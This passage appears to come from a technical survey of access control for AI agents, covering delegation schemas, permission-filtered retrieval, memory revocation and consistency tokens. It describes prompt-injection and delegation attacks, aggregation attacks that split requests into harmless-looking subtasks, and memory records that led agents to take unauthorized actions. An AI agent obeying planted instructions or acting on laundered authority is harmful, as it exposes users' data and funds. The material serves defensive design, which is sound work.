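A request such as "resolve the complaint" has to be translated into tuples. Auth0 suggests asking a language model, before the agent starts, which tools the request needs. Intent-based access control, a system that Ibrahim and Li attribute to Potti, also determines which files the agent may use and which recipients it may send to.

*Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t*, a first-hand account of the system, describes a user who asks an agent to email Bob a summary of a meeting report. A separate language model reads the request and the user's address book, finds Bob's address, and issues permissions only to read that file and email that address. The system stores these permissions as tuples in OpenFGA. If the report contains an instruction to forward everything to an attacker, the agent may try, but no tuple allows it to email the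 attacker. The separate model doesn't read documents or calendar entries, because outsiders can plant text in them. The schema also has a "blocked" relation, which lets the company forbid tools such as the command line even if the model grants them by mistake.

The developer tested two modes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts malicious instructions in the data agents read. Strict mode grants only what the request names, while permissive mode also grants steps the request probably implies.

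| | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, out of 240 | 0 | 3 |
| Tasks completed without asking the user | 33.3% | 65.8% |

All three successful attacks used broad permissions, such as permission to email anybody. The developer estimates that strict mode would complete about 80% of tasks if users approved the missing steps. Interpreting the request took about 5.5 seconds, and each later check took about 9 milliseconds.

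Alice's request shows a limit of this approach. "Resolve the complaint" doesn't mention order-88, which helper finds in the case file, so strict mode would require asking her about the refund. The company could instead give the task permission to refund any order on the Acme account, and use the graph to check which orders belong to that account. Text in the file could then lead helper to refund the wrong Acme order, but not another customer's order.

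In *From Scopes To Intent*, Hingnikar and Aguiar demonstrate this kind of authorization for Okta and state that inferring intent is not a solved problem. Auth0 adds that a model may produce a name such as "the design channel" when the tuple needs the channel's identifier. If the application can't find the identifier, it should ask the user, because granting access to every channel would give the agent more than the task needs. Users may also extend a request, for example by asking for a meeting and then asking the agent to send out the agenda, which needs new permissions.

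### Delegation chains in a graph

Helper may pass part of its task to another agent. Surapani and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one of the emails asks for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment.

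For sub-agents, OpenFGA offers a choice between sharing the parent's task, with all its permissions, and creating a new task with fewer. Ibrahim and Li treat the chain itself as part of the access rule. They distinguish six types of delegation:

| Type | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Anything the user may do |
| Scoped | Only certain actions, or act on certain resources |
| Conditional | Act only while a test holds, such as being in the EU |
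| Depth-bounded | Pass authority on at most K times |
| Temporal | Act only within a set period |
| Group | Act only if several people authorize it, such as two out of three |

A shortened version of their schema, with a folder as the resource, looks like this:

```
type agent
  relations
    define delegatee: [agent]
    define can_execute_on_my_behalf: delegatee or can_execute_on_my_behalf from delegatee

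type user
  relations
    define delegatee: [agent]
    define can_execute_on_my_behalf: delegatee or can_execute_on_my_behalf from delegatee

type session
  relations
    define actor: [agent]

type scope
  relations
    define parent: [scope]
    define holder: [session]
    define agents: actor from holder or agents from parent

type folder
  relations
    define in_scope: [scope]
    define viewer: [user]
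    define agents_in_scope: agents from in_scope
    define delegated_agents: can_execute_on_my_behalf from viewer
    define can_view: viewer or (agents_in_scope and delegated_agents)
```

A session represents one running instance of an agent. A scope is an area of work, such as a department or project, and can sit inside a larger one. An agent can view a folder if it has a session in the folder's scope and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who can view the folder.

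Suppose Alice delegates to helper, which delegates to a sub-agent named "searcher":

```
user:alice#delegatee@agent:helper
agent:helper#delegatee@agent:searcher
session:s1#actor@agent:searcher
scope:support#holder@session:s1
folder:acme#in_scope@scope:support
folder:acme#viewer@user:alice
```

When searcher asks to view the Acme folder, the engine follows the folder to the support scope, then to session s1 and searcher. It also follows the folder to Alice, then to helper and searcher. Both paths exist, so the engine allows the call. Only searcher needs a session in the scope, so if the company ends helper's session, searcher keeps its access until someone deletes a delegation or ends searcher's session.

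The schema follows delegations to any depth. To limit the depth to K, Ibrahim and Li suggest a separate relation for each level. Level 0 contains the agents that Alice delegated to directly, and level 1 adds the agents that those agents delegated to. The agent searcher cannot access a folder whose rule uses level 0. For group delegation, another program has to count the approvals before it stores the tuple.

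A company that already has a schema for its employees doesn't have to rewrite it. Ibrahim and Li define an "overlay" operation that keeps each existing rule and adds a branch for agents:

new permission = old permission ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents delegated by people with the old permission).

They prove that the overlay doesn't change what any person can do. Their main theorem concerns agents. If agent a has permission r on object o, then there is a person u such that

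- u has permission r on o under the original schema,
- a chain of valid delegations leads from u to a, and
- a has an active session in a scope that covers o.

The proof holds only if the company keeps agents separate from people in the schema and derives agents' access only from people who already have the permission.

### What the overlay costs

Ibrahim and Li tested the overlay in OpenFGA, using synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They ran 1,000 operations in each test, all of them checks when they used the original schema. With the overlay, a fifth were writes, each storing three tuples: a new delegation, a session for the agent and a place for that session in a scope.

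The largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 tuples. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every test, and the median write took 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds. Median check times rose by at most 32%, but mean check times rose to as much as 2.2 times the baseline, so some checks became much slower. An agent that makes hundreds of calls will probably encounter a few of these slow checks. Ibrahim and Li report means and medians but not how long the slowest checks took.

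In the largest test, the overlay added less than 3% more tuples but more than doubled the mean time, so graph size can't explain much of the slowdown. The longer rules or the writes that ran between checks may be responsible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Still, all the tests ran on a laptop processor with an untuned engine, so the typical delay looks acceptable for most agents.

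### When Alice and Bob share helper

The theorem guarantees that some authorized person delegated to the agent, but not that that person made the current request. The same gap let Alice refund an order on Erin's account. Suppose Bob handles a customer called Elm and Alice doesn't. Both have delegated to helper, and both customers' folders are in the support scope. Alice asks helper to summarize Elm's complaints.

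Alice has just started a session for Helper in the support scope. The engine receives CHECK(agent:helper, folder:elm#can_view). The check passes, with Bob as the theorem's authorized person, and Alice gets a summary of files she can't open.

In general, if P(u) is what user u may access, the overlay gives helper

scope(helper) ∩ (P(Alice) ∪ P(Bob)),

when Alice's request should get only scope(helper) ∩ P(Alice). Longer chains make this worse. If every agent in the company delegates to the same document-reading agent, that agent gets the union of everyone's access within its scope.

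Ibrahim and Li don't discuss this case. They say the model should make clear why an agent may act "on behalf of user U", and they describe a session as running under a specific delegation. But the session stores only the agent, and the check includes neither a user nor a task.

Revocation has the same gap. If Alice withdraws her delegation while helper is working for her, helper can still open any folder in the scope that Bob can view. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system designed to keep a shared agent's access while at least one independent chain remains valid. This makes sense for Bob's work, which shouldn't stop because Alice withdrew her delegation, but Bob's delegation shouldn't keep Alice's task running.

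A separate identity for each user or task, like the pairing of Alice and helper, avoids the problem. The company could also check the user directly. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway that checks whether the user the agent is working for can access each resource. An agent without a user can't pass a check meant for users. For Alice's request, the gateway would find that she can't view the Elm folder.

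A single check can also do the job if its subject is the task. This schema extends OpenFGA's rule for binding an agent to a task:

```
type task

type user
  relations
    define started: [task]

type agent
  relations
    define task: [task]

type folder
  relations
    define viewer: [user]
    define granted: [task]
    define calling_agent: [agent]
    define task_can_view: granted and started from viewer and task from calling_agent
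```

The task must have a grant for the folder, a person who can view the folder must have started the task, and the calling agent must be working on it. Suppose Alice started t1, and someone has granted it the Elm folder by mistake:

| Call during t1 | Folder granted to t1 | Alice can view it | Caller is working on t1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helper opens the Acme folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
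| helper opens the Elm folder | Yes | **No** | Yes | Deny |
| drafter opens the Acme folder | Yes | Yes | **No** | Deny |

As with pairings, each task must have exactly one user. The gateway must also take the task number from the session or a credential, not from the model.

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) applies the same principle to longer chains. Each request carries the delegation path it relies on, and the engine does not combine that path with unrelated ones. If one agent on the path shows signs of compromise, the policy can restrict the others on that path while unrelated work continues. Khan and Syed support the design with worked examples, not measurements.

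### Are stored graphs too static for agents?

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that graphs like Zanzibar's suit stable structures, such as departments and shared folders, better than chains that agents build as they run. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument.

Tallam represents the requester as the whole chain. Each participant i has a set of permissions Kᵢ, and may pass on only a subset of it:

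Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ.

The last agent can use only the permissions that appear in every set along the chain, K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ. Each permission also has an expiry time, which an agent can make earlier but not later when passing the permission on. If Alice gives helper permission to read and refund until 5 p.m., helper could give searcher permission to read until 4 p.m., but not until 6 p.m. An attacker who takes over searcher gets at most searcher's permissions.

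The overlay benchmark partly answers the objection. Ibrahim and Li built chains in a stored graph while running checks against it, and a typical new delegation took less than 10 milliseconds to store. That's short compared with the 5.5 seconds Potti's system took to interpret a request.

Tallam has a point in the rest of the objection, which concerns how authority narrows. A path in the overlay shows that helper delegated to searcher, but not how much authority it delegated. The core schema has only one delegatee relation, so if the company extends both viewing and editing to agents, and Alice can edit the folder, searcher can edit it too. Ibrahim and Li say that delegations should narrow along a chain, but they let the policy's designer define "narrower". The company could put conditions on the links or give searcher its own task. If it creates a task, the program that does so has to ensure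 that the task gets no permission its parent lacks.

Tallam's chain records what each participant could do when they delegated, so if Alice loses the Acme account an hour later, the permission stays in the chain until it expires. A graph that derives helper's access from Alice's avoids this problem because it would reflect the change once the company updated her tuple.

Tallam regards the two approaches as complementary. A Zanzibar-style engine would determine each participant's basic permissions, and a separate component would calculate which permissions remain after delegation through the chain. That seems right, provided the system rechecks Alice's current permissions at each call.

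### Two hops with roles and attributes

In RBAC, a chain from Alice through helper to searcher could use only the roles that all three hold:

roles(s) ⊆ roles(Alice) ∩ roles(helper) ∩ roles(searcher).

As with a single hop, another program has to calculate this. *Bounded Agents* notes that the RBAC standard doesn't model delegation that narrows over several hops. The calculation also depends on roles being small enough. If all three hold acme-handler, helper can't pass on permission to read Acme's files without also passing on permission for refunds.

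For attribute rules, an access token can list the chain with one `act` claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "searcher",
    "act": { "sub": "helper" }
  }
}
```

Searcher is the current actor, and helper is the earlier one. If the gateway collects their names into a set, one attribute rule can handle a chain of any length by requiring

actors(call) ⊆ permitted_agents(tool).

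The company has to set this rule itself, because RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only, not to be used in access decisions. The rule also compares fixed permissions, so if helper may generally issue refunds but delegates only reading to searcher, the token needs another field for that limit.

Some tokens carry such limits themselves. A macaroon, for example, is a credential that lets each holder add restrictions but not remove any, so helper could add "read only" before passing it to searcher. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also proposes using cryptography to trace the authority at every hop back to a person's grant.

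| | Roles | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the chain | Outside the standard | Nested claims in a token | Stored links |
| Narrowing at each hop | Only by whole roles | Limits in the token | Conditions or smaller tasks |
| Removing helper from the middle | End searcher's session as well | Reject tokens that name helper | Delete one link |

### Resources acquired during a task

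Some resources don't exist when a task begins, so nobody can grant access to them in advance. Suppose helper writes a summary of the complaint. If the only tuple for the new document links it to t1, deleting the task's tuples leaves a document that nobody can open. The application could put it in the Acme folder, where Alice's colleagues can find it. But if helper also used a confidential file that only Alice can read, the folder's other viewers could read some of that file's contents in the summary. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes the same problem for results that combine several sources, each of which the agent was allowed to read.

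An agent can also acquire things that give it new powers, such as a password, a rented computer or another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that permission to make the call that acquires a resource doesn't settle whether the agent may use it. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated computer with read-only access. The price, payment and delivery are all in order, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential, which a policy that checks only the purchase would miss.

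The system quarantines whatever the provider returns so that the agent can't use it. A program then reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can do, and a second authorization check compares this with the task's limits. If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference to it instead of the credential, and a broker checks each later use.

Budgets are a poor substitute for this second decision. An agent allowed one worker could sign up for four free ones under different names. It could also buy a credential, get a refund and keep the credential. The system therefore counts everything that is still active, regardless of its cost or which grant it came from. It can also forbid combinations, such as permission to read sensitive data together with permission to publish outside the company.

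In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further 18 cases that used real MCP software and Docker, a program for running isolated software, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started anything unauthorized. Zhu and Wang prepared these cases themselves, so they are better evidence that the design works as specified than that it would stop an inventive attacker. The design also depends on providers' records. If the records don't establish what a resource can do or set a safe upper limit on it, the resource stays in quarantine and the agent has to finish the task without it.

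## Filtering retrieved documents by permission

When helper calls read_document(case-file), the policy engine has one file to check. A search call contains only a question, such as "What did we promise Acme about late deliveries?", so the policy engine can't identify the files to check until the results come back. Permission to use the search tool therefore doesn't determine which files helper may read.

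Agents often search company documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant text and puts it in the model's context before the model answers. The software first splits each document into passages, converts each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the software converts the question into an embedding too and fetches the passages with the closest embeddings, perhaps the top ten.

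That calculation doesn't involve permissions. If the company keeps all its documents in one index, the closest passage to Alice's question may come from Delta's contract, which she can't open. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* warns that the model will summarize such a passage for her, so the filter has to run before the text reaches the model.

Without a permission filter, a system may withhold protected facts only because its search fails to find them. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants with a memory of past conversations would withhold protected facts from the wrong person. They often did, but this was because they didn't have the fact, not because they applied a permission. In one system, the conversation containing the fact was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of 73 questions, so better search would probably make that system leak more.

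### Four places to apply permissions

A company can apply permissions at four points, and each access control model contributes something different:

| Where permissions apply | RBAC | ABAC | ReBAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | Compares each file's reader roles with the active roles | Evaluates the rule for each file | Checks each file, following folders and shares |
| In a list made before the search | Looks up which files the roles permit | Turns the rule into a search condition | Runs a list query |
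| In labels stored in the index | Labels passages with roles | Labels passages with attributes, such as the customer | Labels passages with the people or groups that can reach the file |
| In separate indexes | One index per role | One index per value of a stable attribute | One index per team, plus some way to handle individual shares |

In all four, the search must apply both helper's and Alice's permissions, and their identities must come from a credential. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate between an assistant and a document store that combines a role condition with a relationship condition. The gate never reads the text of the request, so a claim such as "I'm the CFO" can't affect its decision.

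### Searching first and checking afterwards

The program fetches candidate passages, asks the policy engine which of their files Alice may read, and gives the language model only the passages from those files. AuthZed's *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate* recommends sending the checks in one bulk request, because sending them one at a time can create a bottleneck. This design works with any of the three access control models, and a rule can depend on facts that change by the minute.

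The difficulty is that most candidates may fail. Suppose Alice can read a share p of the passages, and whether a passage matches her question has nothing to do with whether she may read it. To get k readable passages, the program needs on average

k / p

candidates. If she can read 2% of the passages and the model needs ten, that makes 10 / 0.02 = 500.

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* guide for developers suggests fetching two or three times as many candidates as needed. If a search needs ten passages and the user can read only 2% of them, 30 candidates would contain 0.6 readable passages on average, and more than half of all searches would find none. Fetching 500 candidates would yield ten readable passages on average, but fewer than ten nearly half the time. To get ten in 95% of searches, the program would need to fetch almost 800.

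In practice, permission and relevance are related. Most of Alice's questions concern Acme and Birch, whose files she can read, so she usually needs far fewer candidates. She would need more for a question about a topic that mostly appears in other teams' files. Google's services run a comparable number of checks, tens to hundreds, for a page of search results, which is why Pang and colleagues wanted even Zanzibar's slowest checks to be fast.

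The search itself also becomes slower. Many vector indexes link each embedding to others nearby, and the search follows these links while keeping a list of the best candidates so far. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, define an inflation factor for a role r:

λ = ⌈passages in the index / passages in the index that r may read⌉.

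At 2% access, λ is 50, so a candidate list of 100 has to grow to 5,000. Searching a million passages would then take nearly 40 times as long, based on a timing formula the researchers fitted on their own computer.

Filtering after the search also lets unauthorized text into the search program before the check removes it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a result that this design exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. A program that filters correctly still fetches such text but does not show it to the model. Even with correct filtering, *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that attackers can still recover hidden data from response times and from the filtered results.

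### Listing readable files first

The policy engine can instead list every file Alice may read, and the program can search only those. Alice can then read all ten results, so the program doesn't need to retrieve spare candidates. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* recommends this when a user can read about 1,000 objects and those objects are a small share of the total.

Suppose the company has two million files and, for simplicity, one passage per file:

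| Share a user can read | Files to list first | Candidates to check for ten results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 | 100,000 |
| 0.2% | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 40,000 | 500 |
| 80% | 1,600,000 | 13 |

Listing first is clearly better in the top row, and checking afterwards in the bottom row. For a director who can read 1.6 million files, the program would have to fetch a list of them all to avoid 13 checks. It can't stop after the first thousand names, because the best match may be further down.

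Neither design works well at 2%. OpenFGA gives Google Drive as an example, since a person may have access to many documents that are still a tiny share of the total. One remedy is to list folders instead of files. For Alice, the program could search only the Acme and Birch folders, including subfolders, then check the results. This would miss any file that a colleague outside those teams had shared with her directly, so the program would have to add those files separately.

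With attribute rules, the list is sometimes unnecessary. Partial evaluation turns Alice's rule into a search condition that names only two customers, no matter how many files those customers have.

OpenFGA also suggests a variation that needs fewer checks, in which the program runs one list query and keeps the search results that appear in the list. This doesn't find more readable passages, because if none of 30 candidates is readable, none will be on the list.

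### Storing permission labels in the index

Storing a permission label with each passage lets the search engine exclude passages the user isn't allowed to read. Roles and attributes are easy to store this way. For relationships, the company has to work out in advance which users the relationship graph connects to each file. In OpenFGA's example, a stored tuple that makes Anne a writer of a document becomes two entries, one for write access and one for read access. A program reads the stream of tuple changes and updates the entries.

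Auth0 offers a permissions index that works out in advance which files each user can read and sends the results to the customer's own database as rows to add or delete. The database can then find a user's readable files by looking up that user's rows or joining them to its table of files, even if there are millions of files.

The number of entries in the permission labels depends on whether they name individuals or teams. If a 300-person team gets access to a folder of 10,000 files, labels that name each person need three million entries, while labels that name the team need 10,000. With team labels, the program must look up the user's teams before each search, but the labels don't have to change when people join or leave a team.

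Labels can be out of date, so OpenFGA recommends a final check on the results. The check removes files Alice has lost access to, but it can't add a file someone has just shared with her, because the search never returned it.

If the filter is in the application's code, a developer can forget it or get it wrong. Some databases can enforce it through row-level security, which attaches a rule to a table and applies it to every query. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that pgvector, PostgreSQL's extension for embeddings, inherits this feature. *The Stochastic Deputy* points out that MySQL has no native equivalent, so a company's earlier choice of database may limit how well the company can secure an agent.

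*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in application filters and found that 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked data, while none did with PostgreSQL's row-level filtering. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the researchers simulated, so it is weak evidence of how often real filters fail. Studies in this field often report zero leakage. Liu and colleagues found that 108 of the 118 studies they examined reported an improvement, but researchers almost always tested their own defenses, and only 11 studies let the attacker adapt over several queries.

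Row-level security doesn't necessarily reduce the database's work. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes PostgreSQL as applying the access rule after the similarity search, so the database may still have to go through hundreds of results the user isn't allowed to read.

Some indexes, such as ACORN, apply permission labels during the search. They can miss readable passages because the links between those passages may run through unreadable ones. Han and colleagues measured recall, the share of the ten closest readable passages that a search finds, on a million embeddings with 82 roles. One version of ACORN found less than 40%, and a version with more links found 94–97%. An ordinary shared index with a filter found 90–93% when the questions resembled passages the role couldn't read. Methods that divided the data by role mostly found at least 99%.

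A language model could also infer from a passage's content who should see it, so labels would not be needed. Liu and colleagues describe one such filter, which scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken selections. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the same 389 queries.

### A separate index for each group

If each role has its own index, a search covers only passages that role is allowed to read. This takes more storage because passages that several roles can read are stored once per role. Suppose support and sales can each read 60,000 passages, with 20,000 in common. Two separate indexes would store 120,000 passages, compared with 100,000 in a shared index.

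The overlap grows with more roles. Zhong and colleagues generated permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles over a million Wikipedia passages. A separate index for each role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared index. An index for each combination of roles that a user held took up to 408 times as much and was only slightly faster.

The HoneyBee system puts documents for several roles in one index when this saves enough storage. When roles were arranged like an organization chart, it answered queries up to six times faster than PostgreSQL's row-level security but used 1.4 times the storage. With randomly assigned permissions, it was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage, because there were few natural groups to separate.

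VEDA, a system by Han and colleagues, divides the data more finely. It starts with one block for each exact set of roles, which in the example gives a support block, a sales block and a block that both can read. It then copies or merges blocks within a storage limit. A search begins with blocks that contain only readable passages. If it finds ten close matches there, it can often stop searching the mixed blocks early, and most of the wasted work occurs in those blocks. With a limit of 1.1 times the original storage, VEDA was on average 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee across three datasets.

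Han and colleagues used one shared index with a filter for users who could read more than 80% of the data, because dividing the data no longer helped. Both teams used artificial role-based permissions. A company where people share individual files could have thousands of different sets of readers, and a rule that depends on the time of day doesn't define a lasting group. Separate indexes therefore suit stable divisions, such as customers or departments, with another filter for the exceptions.

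### Text that no longer belongs to a document

All four designs assume that each piece of text belongs to a file with known permissions. When a program splits a file into passages, it has to store the file's identifier with every passage so the engine can check the file's permissions. The program also has to decide what to do when parts of a file need different protection, as with the password that a customer pasted into the Acme case file.

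Filtering by permission is more complicated for databases. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates permissions for customers, business areas and individual fields. If Alice asks how Acme's complaints compare with Delta's, she may be allowed to see only one customer's complaints. A clarifying question can also reveal restricted information. If three customers have "Acme" in their names and the agent asks Alice which one she means, she learns of two other customers that she may not be allowed to know exist. The system therefore has to check permissions before it offers the choice.

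Some RAG systems have a language model extract people, companies and relationships from the documents and build a graph with a short description of each. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that descriptions taken from a document still reach the model after a filter has removed the document's passages. A description of Delta could combine sentences from three files, one of them confidential. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks permission at each step as it moves through such a graph, but those checks help only if each description has its own permissions.

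Embeddings need protection too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that attackers can recover approximate text from an embedding even if the system doesn't store the text. Deleting a file may not be enough. Liu and colleagues describe an index in which deleted embeddings remained recoverable until someone rebuilt the index.

Filtering a model's answers is a poor substitute for filtering what it reads. Liu and colleagues tested an answer filter that removed text matching a protected source. Word-for-word copying of long passages fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

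### Agent memory after a revoked right

Suppose helper summarizes the Acme case file on Monday and saves the summary in its memory. On Friday, Alice moves to another team and loses access to Acme. If she asks about Acme the following week, helper can answer from the summary without opening the file, so the file's permission check never runs.

One solution is to record the sources of every memory and check all of them each time helper uses it:

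readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(source n).

When Alice loses access to any one of its sources, she also loses access to the summary. The program has to check each source separately or use an engine that can require access to all of them, because the rule `viewer from source` in a relationship schema admits anyone who can view at least one.

This rule can be too strict. Only someone who handles all 40 accounts could read a count of last year's complaints across them, even though the total may be harmless. In that case, a person with authority over the data can give the result its own permissions. The rule also doesn't affect text already in the model's context or in an email the helper has sent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* raises the same problem for results that an agent derived before someone revoked access to the source.

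Checking permissions on memories before ranking them can also improve answers. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a system with no permission filter included forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 contexts. Two designs that filtered first included none in 200,000 contexts. They also retrieved about 30 percentage points more of the evidence the user was allowed to see in the top five results, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places. A design that filtered after the search retrieved just as much, but each test had only eight distracting items, so the filter never ran out of candidates.

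Memory becomes more dangerous if it also records what people have authorized. Alice might permit a refund on order-88 until Friday, but helper might remember that she permits refunds on Acme orders. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that kept such a record only if its cited sources came from people entitled to grant permission. The remaining records still authorized 149 of 2,772 requests that should have failed (5.4%), because a record can name the right person but misstate what they allowed, for how long, or whether they later withdrew it. In 30 of these cases, agents took the unauthorized action in 58 of 60 runs, but never did so when given an accurate record. An agent can use its memory to decide what to request, but the policy engine should rely on its own record of who permitted what.

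### Answers that combine readable sources

Suppose a manager can read a team's total payroll for March and for April, and a staff list showing that only Bob joined in April. If nobody else's pay changed, subtracting March's total from April's gives Bob's salary, which the manager has no right to see. The manager passes the permission check for each of the three files, and would also pass the check for a summary restricted to people who can read all three.

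*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls this aggregation inference. It cites an attack that splits a request into subtasks that each look harmless but together break a company's policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. The manager could do the payroll subtraction by hand, but an agent can combine hundreds of files in seconds and may include the result in a report even if nobody asked for it.

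A role or a relationship check considers one file at a time, so it can't detect the combination. An attribute rule could, if another program records what the manager has already read:

forbid read_document if file = april_payroll ∧ march_payroll ∈ user.files_read

The record has to cover all of a user's sessions, or the manager could read one file on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Someone also has to foresee each dangerous combination. Two million files form about two trillion pairs, so the company can write rules only for a few obviously sensitive pairs. For small teams, keeping monthly payroll totals out of the index may be simpler.

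## Stale permissions when agents act fast

Alice moves to another team, and an administrator removes her from the Acme account while the agent helper is halfway through a job for her. The agent's next call may still succeed if the policy engine is using a copy of the permissions that is several seconds old. A person might open one more file in that time, but an agent can make hundreds of calls.

### The new enemy problem

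Delays are most dangerous when someone changes a permission and then relies on the change. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem and give two examples.

In the first, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list and then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder. The documents inherit the folder's permissions, so Bob shouldn't see them. But if a server applies the move before the removal, Bob can see them until the removal takes effect.

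In the second case, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add new text. If the server checks Bob against the old access list, he can read the new text.

Alice acted in the right order both times. If she had asked an agent instead of Charlie, the new text might have followed Bob's removal by less than a second, leaving little time for the removal to reach every server.

### Snapshots and consistency tokens

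Zanzibar, Google's authorization system, keeps copies of permission data in more than 30 places around the world so that a check can usually use one nearby. It limits how old the data for each check may be. Fetching the latest data every time would be slow, and checks would fail whenever the connection failed.

Spanner, the database underneath, gives every write a timestamp. If change x came before change y and could have influenced it, then T(x) < T(y). A check uses a snapshot, which contains every write up to a given time and none after it. This solves the problem in the folder example, because any snapshot that includes Charlie's move also includes Bob's removal, and in any earlier snapshot the new documents aren't in the folder yet.

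Snapshots alone don't solve the second example, because the new text is in the document store and has no tuple of its own. Zanzibar handles this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie, that limits how old the permission data may be.

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar answers from the latest snapshot and returns a token that encodes the snapshot's timestamp, T(c).
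2. The document service saves the token and the text together, in one transaction.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the token with the check. Zanzibar must then use a snapshot with T ≥ T(c).

Alice removed Bob before T(c), so the check takes his removal into account.

### Cached answers and response times

The token sets a minimum freshness for the snapshot, a rule Pang and colleagues call "at-least-as-fresh" semantics. Zanzibar can use any newer snapshot, so it usually picks one already available nearby.

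Zanzibar also rounds the snapshot's time up, for example to the next full second or ten seconds. Spanner's timestamps are precise to a microsecond, so without rounding, almost every check would use its own snapshot and couldn't share cached results with other checks. Rounding up can't make the data older than the token allows. If the rounded time is still in the future, the read waits until then.

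When many identical checks arrive at once, a Zanzibar server runs one and makes the others wait to share its result. Of the checks that servers received from other Zanzibar servers, about 10% were answered from the cache and another 12% by sharing results. Together with similar savings elsewhere, this prevented 500,000 internal requests per second from overloading the servers that handle popular groups.

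Google measured response times over a week in December 2018 and divided requests by the age of their tokens. If a token was more than ten seconds old, a nearby copy could usually answer. If it was newer, the server often had to fetch data from another region. Checks with older tokens were about 100 times as common, and at their slowest during that week they took:

| Share of checks | Completed within about |
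|---|---|
| 50% | 3 milliseconds |
| 95% | 11 milliseconds |
| 99% | 20 milliseconds |
| 99.9% | 93 milliseconds |

Checks with newer tokens were significantly slower, and agents could make these checks more common. If an agent edits a file and reads it back a second later, the file's token is only one second old, and the agent might do this all day.

### Revocations that a token can miss

A token guarantees that a check includes every permission change made before someone saved the content, but the check may miss changes made afterwards.

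Suppose someone last edited the Acme case file on Monday. The administrator removes Alice from the account at 10:00:00 on Friday, and helper asks to read the file for her at 10:00:03. The token from that edit permits any snapshot since Monday. The engine uses one from 09:59:58, in which Alice still handles Acme, and allows the call.

For a human reader this is usually tolerable, since Alice could have read the same text on Thursday. But she may never have opened most of Acme's files, and helper could copy many of them in those few seconds.

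SpiceDB calls its version of these tokens ZedTokens. AuthZed's *Consistency* advises applications to store a new one whenever someone changes the content or adds or removes access. In Alice's case, however, the administrator changed the account, not the case file, so the application would have to store the new token with the account and use it when checking every file under it. AuthZed mentions this requirement for hierarchies in a single sentence, so developers could easily overlook it.

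Calls that change something need more current permission data than calls that only read. AuthZed's *Consistency is the key to performance and safety* gives the example of a user who has lost access to a document and then tries to delete it. The deletion should fail. Zanzibar's check before an edit carries no token and always uses the latest snapshot. A gateway for agents could likewise accept slightly old permission data for read_document but require the latest for issue_refund.

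*Consistency model*, from the open-source authorization project Kessel, describes a separate call for checking permissions before an update. This call always uses fully current data. Kessel can also look up the newest token for a resource in its own database, so the calling application doesn't have to store one.

### Defaults in OpenFGA and SpiceDB

OpenFGA and SpiceDB both let the caller choose a consistency mode for each check, and both default to the fastest. The effects differ because SpiceDB caches results by default, while OpenFGA does so only if a company turns caching on.

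| | OpenFGA | SpiceDB |
|---|---|---|
| Default mode for checks | MINIMIZE_LATENCY | minimize_latency |
| Caching by default | Off | On |
| Age of the data by default | Current | Up to about 5.5 seconds |
| Mode that bypasses the cache | HIGHER_CONSISTENCY | fully_consistent |
| Mode that takes a token as a minimum | None yet | at_least_as_fresh |
| Mode for one exact snapshot | None | at_exact_snapshot |

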